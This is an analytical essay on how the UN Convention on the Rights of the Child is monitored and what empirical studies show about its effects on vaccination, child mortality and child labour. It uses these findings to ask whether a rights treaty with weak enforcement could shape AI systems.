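# Can a Rights Treaty with Weak Enforcement Steer Global AI Behaviour? The Record of the Convention on the Rights of the Child

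## What does the Convention on the Rights of the Child require, and who checks?

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (the Convention) is a 1989 treaty that obliges almost every state in the world to protect a long list of children's rights. No one can fine or expel a state that ignores it. That makes it a useful test of whether a treaty made of broad rights, with weak enforcement, can change what AI systems do around the world. A treaty can affect those systems only through the states and companies that build, permit and deploy them.

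Governments can write rules for AI as rights duties or as technical requirements. A rights duty obliges the state to protect a named interest but lets it choose how. Under Article 16 of the Convention, for example, no child may suffer arbitrary interference with his or her privacy, and each state must work out what that means for schools, police or phone apps. A technical requirement sets a condition that an inspector can test. A hypothetical AI rule might bar a company from offering a chatbot to under-18s until the company has run a published set of 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and the chatbot has given no harmful instructions in any of them.

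Article 16 covers a chatbot that stores a child's conversations, even though its drafters had never seen a chatbot, whereas a test written for this year's chatbots may be useless in three years. But two governments can interpret the article's ban on "arbitrary interference" with a child's privacy in opposite ways and both say they comply, which is much harder to do with a count of failed tests.

International bodies have already used treaties and statements on rights to address AI. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. In January 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the committee of experts that monitors the Convention launched a joint statement on AI and the rights of the child, which 13 UN and other international entities signed. Sophie Kiladze, who chairs the committee, called it the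 first international "soft-law" framework on children's rights across the AI life cycle, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of the Child Opens One Hundred and First* (2026), a summary of a September 2026 meeting. Soft law is not legally binding, so the statement has even less legal force than the Convention.

### Who joined, and what they took on

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on 20 November 1989, and it entered into force on 2 September 1990, thirty days after the twentieth state had joined. A state becomes legally bound by ratifying the Convention or by acceding to it, which has the same effect but skips the signing stage. Signing alone commits a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. *1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child*, an entry in the treaty database of the Centre for International Law in Singapore, listed 196 parties in March 2026.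 These were 192 of the 193 UN members plus the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See and the State of Palestine.

The United States is the only one of the 193 UN members that has not ratified the convention. It signed in February 1995, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate for approval. Its absence matters more for AI than most other states' would, because many of the biggest AI developers are American. Other governments can still regulate what those companies offer to children within their borders.

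States joined very quickly. Of the 135 parties listed alphabetically from Afghanistan to Panama in a copy of the UN's official register, *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, 131 had joined by the end of 1995. One of the other four, Montenegro, did not become independent until 2006. Some states joined with reservations, which are statements that exclude or limit a provision for the state making them. Article 51 allows any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Iran made a sweeping one, declaring that it would not abide by the Convention wherever the text conflicted with domestic law or Islamic standards. Indonesia and Myanmar also made reservations but later withdrew them. Because of such reservations, the count of 196 parties overstates how much the parties have agreed to.

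UNICEF's *Convention on the Rights of the Child text* has 54 articles. The first 41 set out children's rights and the state's matching duties, from birth registration to juvenile justice. They cover everyone under eighteen unless national law sets an earlier age of majority.

Article 4 requires states to take "all appropriate legislative, administrative, and other measures" to put the rights into practice. For economic, social and cultural rights, such as health care and schooling, it requires them to act only "to the maximum extent of their available resources" and, where needed, with international help. Articles 24 and 28, on health and education, also refer to achieving the right "progressively". A poor state with too few clinics is therefore not automatically in breach of the treaty, but a state that tortures a child in custody is, whatever its budget.

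The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2003), in its fifth published interpretation of the treaty, gave states little room to use scarce resources as an excuse. The burden is on the state to show that it has used its resources to the maximum and sought help where necessary. Even a state with plainly inadequate means must strive for the widest possible enjoyment of the relevant rights, with special attention to the most disadvantaged groups. But neither the interpretation nor Article 4 specifies what share of a budget is enough, and the Convention does not list which rights count as economic, social or cultural.

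Article 3, the best-interests principle, requires that children's best interests be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning them. Because the text says "a" rather than "the", officials may weigh other considerations against the child's interests, and sometimes these will outweigh them. Article 21 sets a stronger standard for adoption, where the child's best interests must be "the paramount consideration".

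Article 3 covers the actions of public or private social welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. That list does not obviously include an ordinary software company, and the Convention's duties fall on states in any case. The Convention therefore affects a chatbot maker, if at all, through what its regulators and courts do under Articles 3 and 4.

A few provisions look more like technical rules, because an outsider can check compliance without deciding what is "appropriate". Article 37 bans the death penalty for offences committed before the age of eighteen, and Article 38 bars states from recruiting children under fifteen into their armed forces. The Convention's open-ended duties greatly outnumber these testable ones.

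### The Committee and its tools

Article 43 set up the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (the Committee) to examine states' progress. The states parties nominate and elect its eighteen members for four-year terms. Members serve as independent experts, not as representatives of their governments. *The Committee on the Rights of the Child*, a guide from Child Rights Connect, a network of children's rights organisations, describes the Committee's approach as non-confrontational, with the aim of holding a constructive discussion that ends in recommendations.

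The Committee's main tool is the state report. Each party must report two years after the Convention enters into force for it and every five years after that, setting out the measures it has taken and the difficulties it has met. The Committee questions the government in Geneva, also using evidence from children's organisations and UN agencies, and then publishes findings and recommendations for that state, known as concluding observations. These are not legally binding, as Article 45 empowers the Committee to make only "suggestions and general recommendations".

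The second tool is the general comment, a published interpretation of the Convention addressed to all states, such as the 2003 reading of Article 4. General comments do not bind states either, although some courts and officials treat them as authoritative. The Committee uses them to apply the 1989 text to things its drafters could not have foreseen, including digital technology.

The third tool is an optional complaints procedure, created by a separate protocol that was adopted in 2011 and has been in force since April 2014. It allows a child to bring a complaint to the Committee when national remedies have failed. Child Rights Connect's *Ratification Status* counted 53 parties to the protocol, more than half of them in Europe and Central Asia. The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2026), a formal notice to governments, records that Serbia ratified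 on 4 August 2026. That brings the total to 54, a little over a quarter of the Convention's parties.

Not all of those 54 states have accepted the whole procedure. The protocol allows the Committee to open an inquiry into grave or systematic violations, but a state may opt out, and Monaco did. One state may complain about another only if both have made a further declaration. Fourteen have done so, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child*). Fewer governments have accepted the procedures that expose them more to adverse findings.

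The Committee is also short of time. With 196 parties each reporting every five years, it would need to review about 39 states a year. It reviewed 24 in 2024, and the number has since fallen to 15, according to *UNGA81* (2026), an article by the International Service for Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation. Each state would be reviewed about every eight years at the 2024 rate, and about every thirteen at the current one. The immediate cause of the drop is a cash shortage at the UN, which led it to cancel one of the Committee's three sessions in 2026.

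States are late too. On 1 September 2026, UN Geneva recorded 59 overdue reports and another 57 waiting for review. That month, Lesotho was due to answer questions on its third to seventh reports, combined in one document. The reporting deadline is about as precise as any rule in the Convention, but that has not been enough to make governments meet it.

### What the Convention lacks

The Convention has no enforcement mechanism, meaning a penalty for non-compliance such as a fine, a trade restriction, suspension or expulsion. Article 52 also lets any state leave on one year's notice.

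The Convention gives no court compulsory power over all its parties. No article sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for cases between states. Some states have accepted that court's jurisdiction in general and could in principle sue one another over the Convention, but most have not. The European Court of Human Rights consults the Convention, but only to help interpret its own treaty, which covers only part of the world.

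The Convention calls for penalties in one place, Article 32, which obliges states to back their child labour laws with "appropriate penalties or other sanctions". The drafters thus accepted that employers may need the threat of punishment, but they included no similar penalties for governments.

A commentary on Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* (2026) concedes that the Committee "cannot compel states" and attributes its power to sustained public scrutiny and its authority as interpreter of the treaty. It points out that governments at war, including Russia, Ukraine and Israel, still send delegations to Geneva to answer questions. Their attendance is evidence that governments care how they look, but it does not show whether they then behave differently.

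### Compliance, effect and the chain between them

Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, and effect is the change the rule caused, compared with what would have happened without it. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a treaty obliges states to put every child in primary school. In a rich state, attendance rises from 94% at ratification to 98% ten years later, but it would have reached 98% anyway, so compliance is almost perfect and the effect is zero. In a poor state, attendance rises from 50% to 70%, when it would otherwise have reached 58%. Compliance is low because three children in ten are still out of school, but the treaty raised attendance by twelve percentage points.

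Anyone deciding whether AI needs a similar treaty wants the second kind of number, which is harder to get because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Researchers have to estimate that, usually by comparing states that joined with states that did not. Nearly all states joined the Convention within about six years, so there are few non-members for comparison.

Ratification changes children's lives only if the state changes its law and officials and others then change what they do. India shows how slowly this can happen and how hard it is to separate the causes. It joined the Convention in December 1992 with a declaration that it would phase in the article on child labour. In 2016, almost 24 years later, its parliament banned nearly all employment of children under fourteen, with exceptions for family businesses and entertainment. But a 2009 law had already made schooling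 compulsory from six to fourteen, and that could explain the ban without the treaty. The ban also does not show how many children stopped working.

Each link can fail separately, and different evidence on the Convention bears on different links. Statistical comparisons of child health or child labour before and after ratification test the whole chain at once, so they cannot easily show which link failed. Incorporation, which means making the treaty part of national law so that courts and officials must apply it, concerns the step from joining to law. General comments concern the same step, because they spell out what the law should contain. In its reviews, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child presses governments on both law and practice. Appearances are most likely to mislead when judging practice. After ratification, many governments created children's ombudspersons, ministers for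 children and special budgets. The Committee itself granted that some of these might seem "largely cosmetic", but argued that they at least reflected a higher political priority for children.

Treaties with sanctions can penalise states that stop after the first link in the chain from treaty to practice. For AI the chain is longer, because it is mostly companies that have to change what they do. The 2024 AI treaty, like the Convention, starts with the duties of states, while a technical standard can take effect much further along the chain, where a company must meet it to sell a product. Companies also sometimes change their systems for reasons unrelated to any treaty, such as a lawsuit or the loss of an advertiser, so any estimate of a treaty's effect on AI has to exclude those changes.

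## Did children fare better in countries that ratified?

Children have fared much better almost everywhere since the Convention came into force in 1990. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (Reinbold, 2019) cites UNICEF figures showing that by the late 2010s infant mortality had fallen by 53% and deaths before the age of five by 56%. But most measures of child well-being were already improving before 1990, so these figures cannot show how much the treaty contributed.

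Almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers have little to go on except when each one joined. The United States has not ratified it, but researchers can't use American infant mortality to estimate what would have happened in Mali or Nepal without the treaty. Of the 194 countries Reinbold counted, 62 became bound in 1990, 62 in 1991 or 1992, and 70 in 1993 or later. Researchers can therefore compare states that had joined with states that had not yet joined, but only for a few years in the early 1990s.

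However, states chose when to ratify. A government that joined in the first months may already have cared about children and been building clinics. Its children would then do better after ratification than children elsewhere, and a careless comparison would make the treaty look responsible. This selection effect can also hide a real benefit. Some governments join rights treaties to attract money or deflect criticism, and if those with the worst records hurried to join, the treaty would look useless even if it helped.

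### How a treaty without penalties might work

No outsider can penalise a state that breaks the Convention, so any effect must come about in another way. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, argued that it comes from domestic mobilisation, in which people use the treaty to put pressure on their own government.

Ratification puts a subject on the national agenda that ministers might otherwise never have discussed. Lawyers can also cite the treaty in court where it has legal force and judges are independent enough to use it. Campaigners can point to a public promise, which helps them find allies and makes it more embarrassing for a government to ignore them. Simmons's detailed cases come from other treaties. Women's groups in Japan, for instance, used the UN treaty on discrimination against women to press parliament for equal treatment at work.

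Simmons's theory also predicts that treaties affecting a government's hold on power, such as a ban on torture, will matter most in states that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, and she finds gains there. People under a stable dictatorship may badly want change but cannot organise for it, while people in a stable democracy can organise but already have most of the rights. Few governments need to deny children vaccines to stay in power, so she expected less resistance to the Convention. The vaccination gain she reports is for measles and appears in middle-income countries, so it varies with wealth more than with regime type.

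Her statistics had to account for selection. She compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting national traits would not distort the results, and controlled for each calendar year, so that worldwide events would not be mistaken for treaty effects. She also used instrumental variables, which affect whether or when a state joins but have no other influence on children. For example, a state that needs only a minister's signature to ratify will join sooner than a neighbour that needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, for reasons unrelated to its clinics. If its children also start doing better sooner, the treaty is a good candidate for the cause. The argument fails if the ratification procedure affects children in some other way, and nobody can prove that it does not. A federal state with a slow procedure, for instance, may also run its vaccination programme differently.

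Simmons found less child labour after ratification. She also found changes in military recruitment rules under the Convention and its later protocol on children in armed conflict. Her measles result was only weakly significant, according to Reinbold, and she found no significant effect on coverage with three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). An estimate is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than one time in twenty.

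The child labour finding is the most striking of these, but it has the weakest data behind it. Reinbold points out that figures for poorer countries are sporadic, especially before the 1990s, and that Simmons had to interpolate many of them, estimating the missing years from the known ones. If a country ran surveys only in 1985 and 1995, a straight line between them would not show a sudden change in 1990. Simmons says her results are, strictly speaking, correlations, though she thinks the rigour of the tests suggests a causal link.

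A treaty can also provoke its opponents. For her doctoral dissertation, Andrea Vilán studied laws on child labour and child marriage in Latin America and interviewed more than 60 campaigners, legislators and officials in six countries. She concluded that strong groups hostile to a rights treaty can keep it out of national law. If she is right, the same treaty may help children in one country and stall in another because of domestic politics.

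### Children's organisations as the link

Boyle and Kim (2009), in *International Human Rights Law, Global Economic Reforms, and Child Survival*, tested the part of the theory about campaigners. They followed 99 poor and middle-income countries from 1983 to 2001 and measured child labour, DTP vaccination, and enrolment in primary and secondary school. For each country and year, they counted how many of two child-rights treaties it had ratified, the Convention and an older International Labour Organization treaty on the minimum working age. They also counted how many of 93 international child-rights organisations the country's citizens or groups belonged to.

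Ratification had no direct effect on any of the four outcomes. Ten more links to the organisations were associated with 2.7 percentage points more DTP coverage, 1.8 points more primary enrolment and 1.3 points more secondary enrolment, but the gain for child labour was close to zero, at 0.17 points. Boyle and Kim also found that ratification was one of the factors that brought the organisations in, even after they allowed for wealth, democracy and the worldwide growth in such groups. They concluded that the treaties help children indirectly, by encouraging activism.

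A rough upper limit on that indirect effect is about two points of vaccination coverage. The average country went from just over five links in 1980 to around thirteen in 2001, and those eight extra links would add about two points if the treaties had caused all of the growth, which they surely did not. The true figure could be higher in the long run, because Boyle and Kim's model tracks changes over three-year steps and small gains can build up. It could also be lower, because organisations may prefer to work where the government is already improving.

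Boyle and Kim warned that they may have found no direct effect because ratification varied so little. Another of their results looks like a selection effect. Countries that had ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, an older and broader treaty, did better on vaccination and on both kinds of schooling. Boyle and Kim treat ratification of that covenant as a sign that a government already accepts economic rights. If so, these countries may have done better because their governments were already willing, not because the covenant changed them.

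This dependence on organisations is consistent with research on other rights treaties. Neumayer (2005), in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights*, found that ratification rarely helps unconditionally, and is more likely to help in more democratic countries and in those with more links to international non-governmental organisations.

### Who could afford to comply

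Vaccinating children costs money, and a government may want to comply with the treaty but be unable to pay. Gauri (2011), in *The Cost of Complying with Human Rights Treaties*, built this into an account of compliance in which a government weighs the benefits of honouring a right, the political control it would lose, the consequences judges and campaigners can impose if it refuses, and the expense. Gauri argued that expense is likely to be the deciding factor for child survival, so richer states should comply more.

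Using instrumental variables, he found that immunisation rates rose after ratification, but only in upper-middle-income and high-income countries. An earlier version, the World Bank working paper *Do international treaties promote development*, concluded that treaties can promote development but need institutional support. The pattern fits Article 4 of the Convention, which ties economic and social rights to available resources. It is still awkward for the treaty's supporters, because the children with most to gain from vaccines live in the poorest countries.

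Palmer, Tomkinson and colleagues (2009), in *Does ratification of human-rights treaties have effects on population health*, found even less. Across 170 countries, ratification of rights treaties had no consistent association with HIV, with deaths of mothers, infants and young children, or with social measures including child labour and corruption. Rich market economies had better health than poorer countries, but treaty status did not account for the difference. Palmer and colleagues recommended stricter conditions for ratifying, better monitoring, and financial help for states that cannot afford the right to health.

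This null result is weak evidence about the Convention in particular. Palmer and colleagues looked at six treaties, and by their own account near-universal ratification of the Convention made "any comparison useless", since there were almost no non-ratifying states to compare with. Their paper is better evidence that an observer can infer very little about the health of a state's people from whether it has ratified a treaty.

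### Vaccination in the early 1990s

Reinbold tried to get round this by focusing on the few years in which joining dates differed, and on poorer countries, where a treaty had more room to make a difference. He compared states that joined in 1990 with states that joined in 1993 or later, including only countries where more than 10 in every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990. That gave 56 early joiners and 43 late ones. Missing data cut these numbers to 43 and 21 for the analysis of deaths, and to 41 and 18 for vaccination.

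The study uses synthetic control, which compares each early joiner with a weighted average of several late joiners. In a made-up example, Nepal might be compared with a blend of 50% Papua New Guinea, 30% Morocco and 20% Comoros. A computer picks the percentages so that the blend's averages for population, income, foreign aid, democracy and the outcome under study between 1985 and 1989 are close to Nepal's. If Nepal's vaccination rate rises faster than the blend's after 1990, the gap is the estimated effect of joining. The study averages these gaps over all the early joiners.

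By this method, vaccination coverage rose by an extra 4 to 5 percentage points, on average, over the first three years. Deaths fell by an extra 1 to 2 per 1,000 births, which was not statistically significant. Reinbold then tested the same question with three methods that earlier researchers had used. Ordinary regression compares countries while adjusting for measured differences such as income. The instrumental-variables analysis used instruments that included Simmons's index of how hard each state makes ratification. Propensity-score matching pairs each early joiner with the late joiner that has the closest combined score. None of the three gave a consistent significant result.

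The table compares the four methods. Vaccination figures are percentage points of coverage, and mortality figures are deaths per 1,000 births. If the treaty helped, the vaccination figures would be positive and the mortality figures negative. The synthetic-control and matching columns average the yearly estimates for 1991 to 1993, while the other two columns give estimates five years ahead.

| Outcome | Early joiners, 1985–89 | Late joiners, 1985–89 | Synthetic control | Regression | Instruments | Matching |
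|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis vaccine | 67% | 84% | +4.3 | +2.3 | +6.1 | −3.0 |
| DTP, first dose | 71% | 84% | +2.6 | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.1 |
| DTP, third dose | 51% | 69% | +5.9 | +2.1 | −1.5 | +8.0 |
| Measles vaccine | 54% | 65% | +4.0 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Polio, third dose | 54% | 69% | +5.2 | +2.1 | −2.1 | +6.7 |
| Infant deaths | 79 | 62 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.1 | +10.6 |
| Deaths under five | 128 | 86 | −0.9 | −2.5 | +1.1 | +27.1 |

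The figure in the bottom right-hand corner almost certainly means that the matching failed, not that joining the Convention killed 27 children in every 1,000. The gap stays near 27 in every year from 1991 to 1998, as it would if the countries had differed from the start. In one of these analyses, Reinbold found that 25 of the 42 early joiners were matched with the same country, Turkey. Synthetic control relies less on any single country. For the tuberculosis vaccine, it drew on fifteen countries, and none of them made up most of the blend for more than twelve of the early joiners.

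Reinbold prefers the synthetic-control estimates and argues that the regressions lacked the statistical power to detect an effect this small. That is plausible, since missing data removed more than a third of the country-years. But the preferred results are less consistently significant than the summary suggests. Of the forty yearly estimates (five vaccines over eight years), eight pass the usual significance threshold, and about two would be expected to pass by chance. None of the eight is for the first DTP dose. The measles estimate rises from about zero in 1991 to 1 point in 1992 and 11 points in 1993. A jump that sudden seems more likely to come from thin data, or from trouble in a few comparison countries, than from a treaty gradually taking effect.

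The comparison countries may have skewed the results. The eighteen late joiners available for the vaccination analysis included Iraq, which lost a war in 1991, and Algeria, where civil war began the following year. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman were also among them, and they are not obvious matches for Mali or Nepal. If war held back vaccination in the countries that made up the twins, the early joiners would look better by comparison even if they had done nothing. Reinbold adjusted for war in the regressions but not when building the twins.

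### Were the early joiners catching up anyway?

Between 1985 and 1989, an average of 51% of infants in the early-joining countries got the third DTP dose, against 69% in the late-joining ones. Countries that start low often improve faster because they can still reach families who live near a clinic, while countries with higher coverage may have only remote villages left to reach. This catch-up growth would make the early joiners look good even if the Convention had never existed.

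Synthetic control removes some of this. It compares a country at 51% with a weighted blend of late joiners whose average was as close to 51% as possible, rather than with the late joiners' overall average of 69%. The match is sometimes poor, because a blend can't have lower coverage than every country in it, so an early joiner with lower coverage than all the late joiners has no exact match. Coverage varied more among the early joiners, so a few of them were probably in that position.

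The larger problem with the method is that Reinbold matched countries on average coverage over the five years, so two countries could be matched even if coverage was rising faster in one. For example, both could average 51% over 1985 to 1989, with coverage rising by two points a year in one and one point a year in the other. If those trends continued without any treaty, the faster country would be 4 points ahead in 1991, 5 in 1992 and 6 in 1993. The average lead of 5 points is as large as the whole effect Reinbold attributes to the Convention.

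Vaccination coverage may have been rising faster in the early joiners anyway. UNICEF had launched a worldwide immunisation campaign in 1985, which should have raised coverage most where it was lowest. The regressions partly account for such trends by adjusting for each country's coverage in the starting year and five years earlier. With that adjustment, the estimates fall by about half, to between 1 and 2.3 points. They remain positive for every vaccine but are no longer statistically significant.

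Reinbold's partial reply is that a statistical test suggested the regressions were not biased by selection, in which case the advantage of synthetic control is mostly precision. But if the regressions are unbiased, their smaller estimate should be taken seriously. It may also be too low, because the regressions measure outcomes five years ahead, when most of the comparison countries had joined too. Reinbold placed the data in a public archive, so anyone could rerun the analysis and match on coverage in each year before 1990. If the twins then tracked the early joiners closely up to 1989 and fell behind only afterwards, the case for the treaty would be much stronger.

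The later years do not show whether ratification caused the gains either. The early ratifiers' lead in the third DTP dose was still 5.6 points in 1997 but had vanished by 1998, and their lead in tuberculosis vaccination vanished the same year. This could have happened because the late ratifiers got the same benefit a few years later, or because the early ratifiers had been catching up and ran out of easy gains.

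### Child deaths without a comparison group

The boldest claim about mortality is that child deaths fell further after ratification than they would have otherwise. Tait, Parnia and colleagues (2020) make this claim in *Did the UN convention on the rights of the child*, which studied 192 countries. All of them had ratified, so there was no comparison group. The study instead used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and treats the gap between that projection and the actual figures as the event's effect. If deaths had been falling by two per 1,000 each year and fell by three a year afterwards, the method would attribute the extra one to the event.

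Tait and colleagues sorted countries into six groups by income and democracy, and tested each group five years and twenty years after ratification. They found a significant difference in nine of the twelve tests, which they estimated at under 5 deaths per 1,000 births in high-income countries and under 15 in low-income ones. They had expected richer countries and democracies to gain more, but found no clear pattern by income or democracy.

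There are three reasons to discount this. Tait and colleagues acknowledge that the real and projected lines on their graphs look "rather similar". They also say that their data cover 1990 to 2015 and that they used five years of observations before each ratification. Both statements cannot be true for most of the sample, because half the countries had joined by 1991. Finally, child deaths in poor democracies fell most steeply between the eighth and fifteenth years after ratification. For a country that joined in 1991, those years are 1999 to 2006, when governments and donors had taken up the UN's Millennium Development Goals, agreed in 2000, which included cutting child deaths.

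An interrupted time series cannot separate the effect of the chosen event from the effects of other events at about the same time, and there were several around 1990. The 1985 immunisation drive was still taking effect. The World Summit for Children met in September 1990, the same month the Convention came into force. World Bank lending was growing, and Boyle and Kim found DTP coverage 1.4 points higher in years when a country agreed a loan with the Bank.

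The summit is the hardest of these to separate from the treaty. Boyle and Kim cite Wade Cole's finding that many countries ratify rights treaties around the time of international conferences that promote them. A head of state might well have come home from New York with both a new vaccination target and a treaty to ratify. The summit doesn't bias Reinbold's comparison if it affected early and late joiners equally. In a study with no comparison group, the summit's whole effect is counted as the treaty's.

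The mortality claim looks weak beside Reinbold's figures. With a comparison group, the estimated reduction in deaths under five was about 1 per 1,000, and from 1995 the estimate became an increase. The estimated reductions for infants and for all under-fives are probably both noise. The reduction was larger for infants, even though deaths under five include infant deaths, which would mean that the Convention increased deaths among children aged one to four.

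There could still be a real effect despite the noise. Reinbold calculated that the extra vaccinations would have covered five to seven million more children a year across less developed countries, and might have been accompanied by about 175,000 fewer deaths, most of them from measles, pertussis and tetanus. That is little more than one death per 1,000 births, which is too small for the mortality analysis to detect reliably, so the vaccination finding is compatible with the lack of a mortality finding.

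Djibouti's experience suggests that money and outside staff raised vaccination rates when treaty membership alone had not. The country joined the convention in 1990, but in 1999 its coverage with four basic vaccines was still between 23% and 26%. By 2003 coverage with each had reached at least 63%, after the government had refitted clinics, trained midwives and set up a national immunisation programme with help from UNICEF, the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the UN Population Fund. Infant deaths fell only from 81 to 75 per 1,000 between 1999 and 2003, and Reinbold uses the case to show that vaccination can rise quickly while mortality lags.

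### How much credit the treaty can take

The evidence of improvement is strongest for vaccination. It suggests that, among poorer countries in the early 1990s, joining early was associated with 1 to 6 extra percentage points of coverage, depending on the vaccine and the method. Regression and synthetic control agree fairly consistently on the direction. The cause is uncertain, because a slightly steeper trend among early ratifiers before 1990 would explain the same numbers. The researchers also disagree about where the gain occurred, which suggests that the effect is not solid. Simmons found it in middle-income countries and Gauri in the richer ones, while Reinbold found it in a group that included some of the poorest countries in the world.

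No study with a comparison group has found that the Convention significantly reduced child deaths. The evidence on child labour comes mainly from Simmons, whose data include many interpolated figures. Boyle and Kim found no direct effect of ratification on child labour or schooling. None of these studies reports harm to children among its main findings, although a 2022 meta-analysis ranked the Convention among the harmful treaties. The studies also cannot separate the effect of joining from that of the reporting duties that came with it.

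Nearly all of this evidence concerns things that health and education ministries already counted. Reinbold wanted to test other aspects of children's lives but could not find consistent yearly data going back to 1985. Nobody has comparable figures for how well states protected children's privacy in 1989 and 1995, so these methods cannot test whether ratification improved protection of the right most relevant to a chatbot that stores children's conversations.

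## What does the reporting cycle achieve without sanctions?

The studies of vaccination and child deaths treat joining the Convention as a single event. But a state that joins also enters the reporting cycle, which the Convention relies on instead of penalties. If the cycle works at all, it probably works slowly, through repetition, so comparing early and late joiners in the 1990s would miss most of its effect.

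### One round, in Argentina

Argentina ratified the Convention in December 1990. Its latest round of reporting ended on 16 September 2024, when the Committee published its concluding observations.

Each round includes a list of issues, a set of written questions to the government that Committee members draw up around a closed meeting called a pre-session. At this meeting, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), members can talk confidentially with children, civil society organisations and UN agencies about a country's record. Traditionally, the government had already submitted its report by then, and the Committee asked about the gaps in it. Under a newer, simplified procedure, which applies unless a state opts out, the questions come first and the government's answers are the report.

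Outside groups send the Committee shadow reports and other submissions. CRIN's *UN committee urges Argentina to lift statute of limitations* (2024), a press release from a children's rights organisation, describes how the group and its Argentine partners asked the Committee to recommend abolishing Argentina's time limits on prosecuting sexual violence against children. Many survivors speak up only as adults, when it may be too late to prosecute.

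The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for two or three meetings of about three hours each. Officials answer on the spot or promise to reply in writing. Some are quite frank. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020), a study of reporting under four UN treaties, quotes an example from June 2010. The Argentine delegation "did not deny" that domestic legislation ran counter to some of the Committee's recommendations, then mentioned recent court rulings.

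In 2024 the Committee on the Rights of the Child called for an end to the time limits. It also objected to Decree 70/2023, an emergency decree President Javier Milei issued in December 2023, and to reforms that closed or downgraded institutions and narrowed children's policies. It urged the government to stop these setbacks and asked for a framework child protection law in every province.

The same document contains evidence of what happened in Argentina after the previous round, in 2018. The Committee on the Rights of the Child found that the country's national plan for children, which covered 2016 to 2019, had limited impact. Five years after that plan ended, the Committee recalled its earlier findings and again recommended a long-term plan with targets, deadlines and funding that all provinces and municipalities would adopt.

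Campaigners got their demand into an official UN document within one reporting round, while Argentina's government let a plan lapse and cut back by decree. That is poor compliance, but it doesn't show whether the process had an effect. Argentina had elected a president committed to shrinking the state, and nobody knows whether he would have cut more without the Committee's scrutiny. To find out whether reporting matters, researchers have to look at many states over many rounds.

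### Four ways a report might change a government

Simmons, who developed the theory of domestic mobilisation, and Cosette Creamer proposed four mechanisms by which reporting could lead to better treatment of people. They looked for signs of each under the Convention and under the UN treaties on civil and political rights, torture, and discrimination against women. They say they examined only whether the conditions for each mechanism exist, not whether any of them causes improvement.

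Creamer and Simmons call one mechanism elite socialisation. Officials who keep meeting the same experts come to share their standards, partly through persuasion and partly because they want the experts' respect. To look for it, Creamer and Simmons read every state report submitted under the four treaties up to 2014 (2011 for torture). They scored each report's quality by how openly the government admitted shortcomings and how specifically it described its remedies, and separately scored how well the report dealt with the committee's previous recommendations.

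Reports under the Convention became more responsive to earlier recommendations over time, but it is less clear whether their quality improved. Reports under all four treaties started out evasive and became more candid, though Creamer and Simmons name the Convention and the civil and political rights treaty as partial exceptions in the later years. The journal first printed wrong versions of their charts for quality, responsiveness and statistical content. According to an erratum, this was due to production errors, and the online version now has the correct charts. The erratum mentions no change to the text.

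Better reports are weak evidence that officials have changed their minds. A ministry can learn to write reports that please the UN committee in Geneva without changing its juvenile prisons. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge the risk that officials will follow the procedure and lose sight of its purpose, which other scholars call "regulatory ritualism". They reply that even people who think they are performing a ritual may be drawn into a real discussion.

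Their second mechanism is learning and capacity building. A government may want to reduce child labour but not know how when families need the income, and the Committee can pass on what has worked elsewhere. Writing a report also forces ministries to collect figures. Creamer and Simmons found that nearly every report under the Convention contained some statistics on outcomes, though they could not check the figures' accuracy. Health and education ministries were counting vaccinations and school places long before the Convention, so the treaty may deserve little credit for those numbers. The evidence that reports came to include more outcome statistics is stronger for civil and political rights, where fewer than one report in ten contained any in 1990.

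Lessons from Geneva are useful only if delegates take them home. In Latin America, delegations to the Committee included policymakers and civil servants from agencies responsible for children, as well as diplomats. Creamer and Simmons treat this as a favourable condition for learning, but offer no direct proof that anyone learned anything. In their small survey of past and present members of the UN's treaty committees, 70% of the 26 respondents agreed that reporting had taught them about common failings and good practice. But the theory is about learning by governments, not by the committee members who examine them.

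Domestic mobilisation is the mechanism closest to Simmons's earlier work. The review gives campaigners a date to organise around and an official statement to contest. Argentine groups, for example, told the committee for the women's treaty that male guards were abusing women in prison, which the government's report had barely mentioned. Between the 1990s and 2014, the number of shadow reports per state report rose sharply for the women's treaty and the civil and political rights treaty, with a smaller but detectable rise for the Convention. The UN has posted shadow reports on the Convention reliably only since 2009, so the Convention trend rests on about six years of reliable data, and some of the earlier growth may reflect better filing.

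Creamer and Simmons also counted Latin American newspaper articles about reviews under the torture and women's treaties. Coverage jumped in the year of the review and stayed above its earlier level the year after. Many of the articles criticised the government. Reviews under the Convention on the Rights of the Child may get similar attention, since children make good newspaper stories, but the study did not cover them.

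Mobilisation can also hinder socialisation. Several governments, including those of Armenia, China, Singapore and Thailand, criticised the committees' reliance on information from outside groups, and Bulgaria warned that unbalanced use of shadow reports could create mistrust. Creamer and Simmons concede that this could weaken persuasion, because people take advice more readily from someone they trust. A committee that cites campaigners' evidence to a minister may help the campaigners but make the minister less open to its advice.

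The fourth mechanism, law development, has the most concrete examples. Judges can use a committee's non-binding statement in a binding judgment. In *Maslov v. Austria* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered Austria's exclusion of a young Bulgarian who had committed offences as a minor. The court cited one of the Committee's general comments and its concluding observations on Austria, and held that a child's best interests include help with returning to society.

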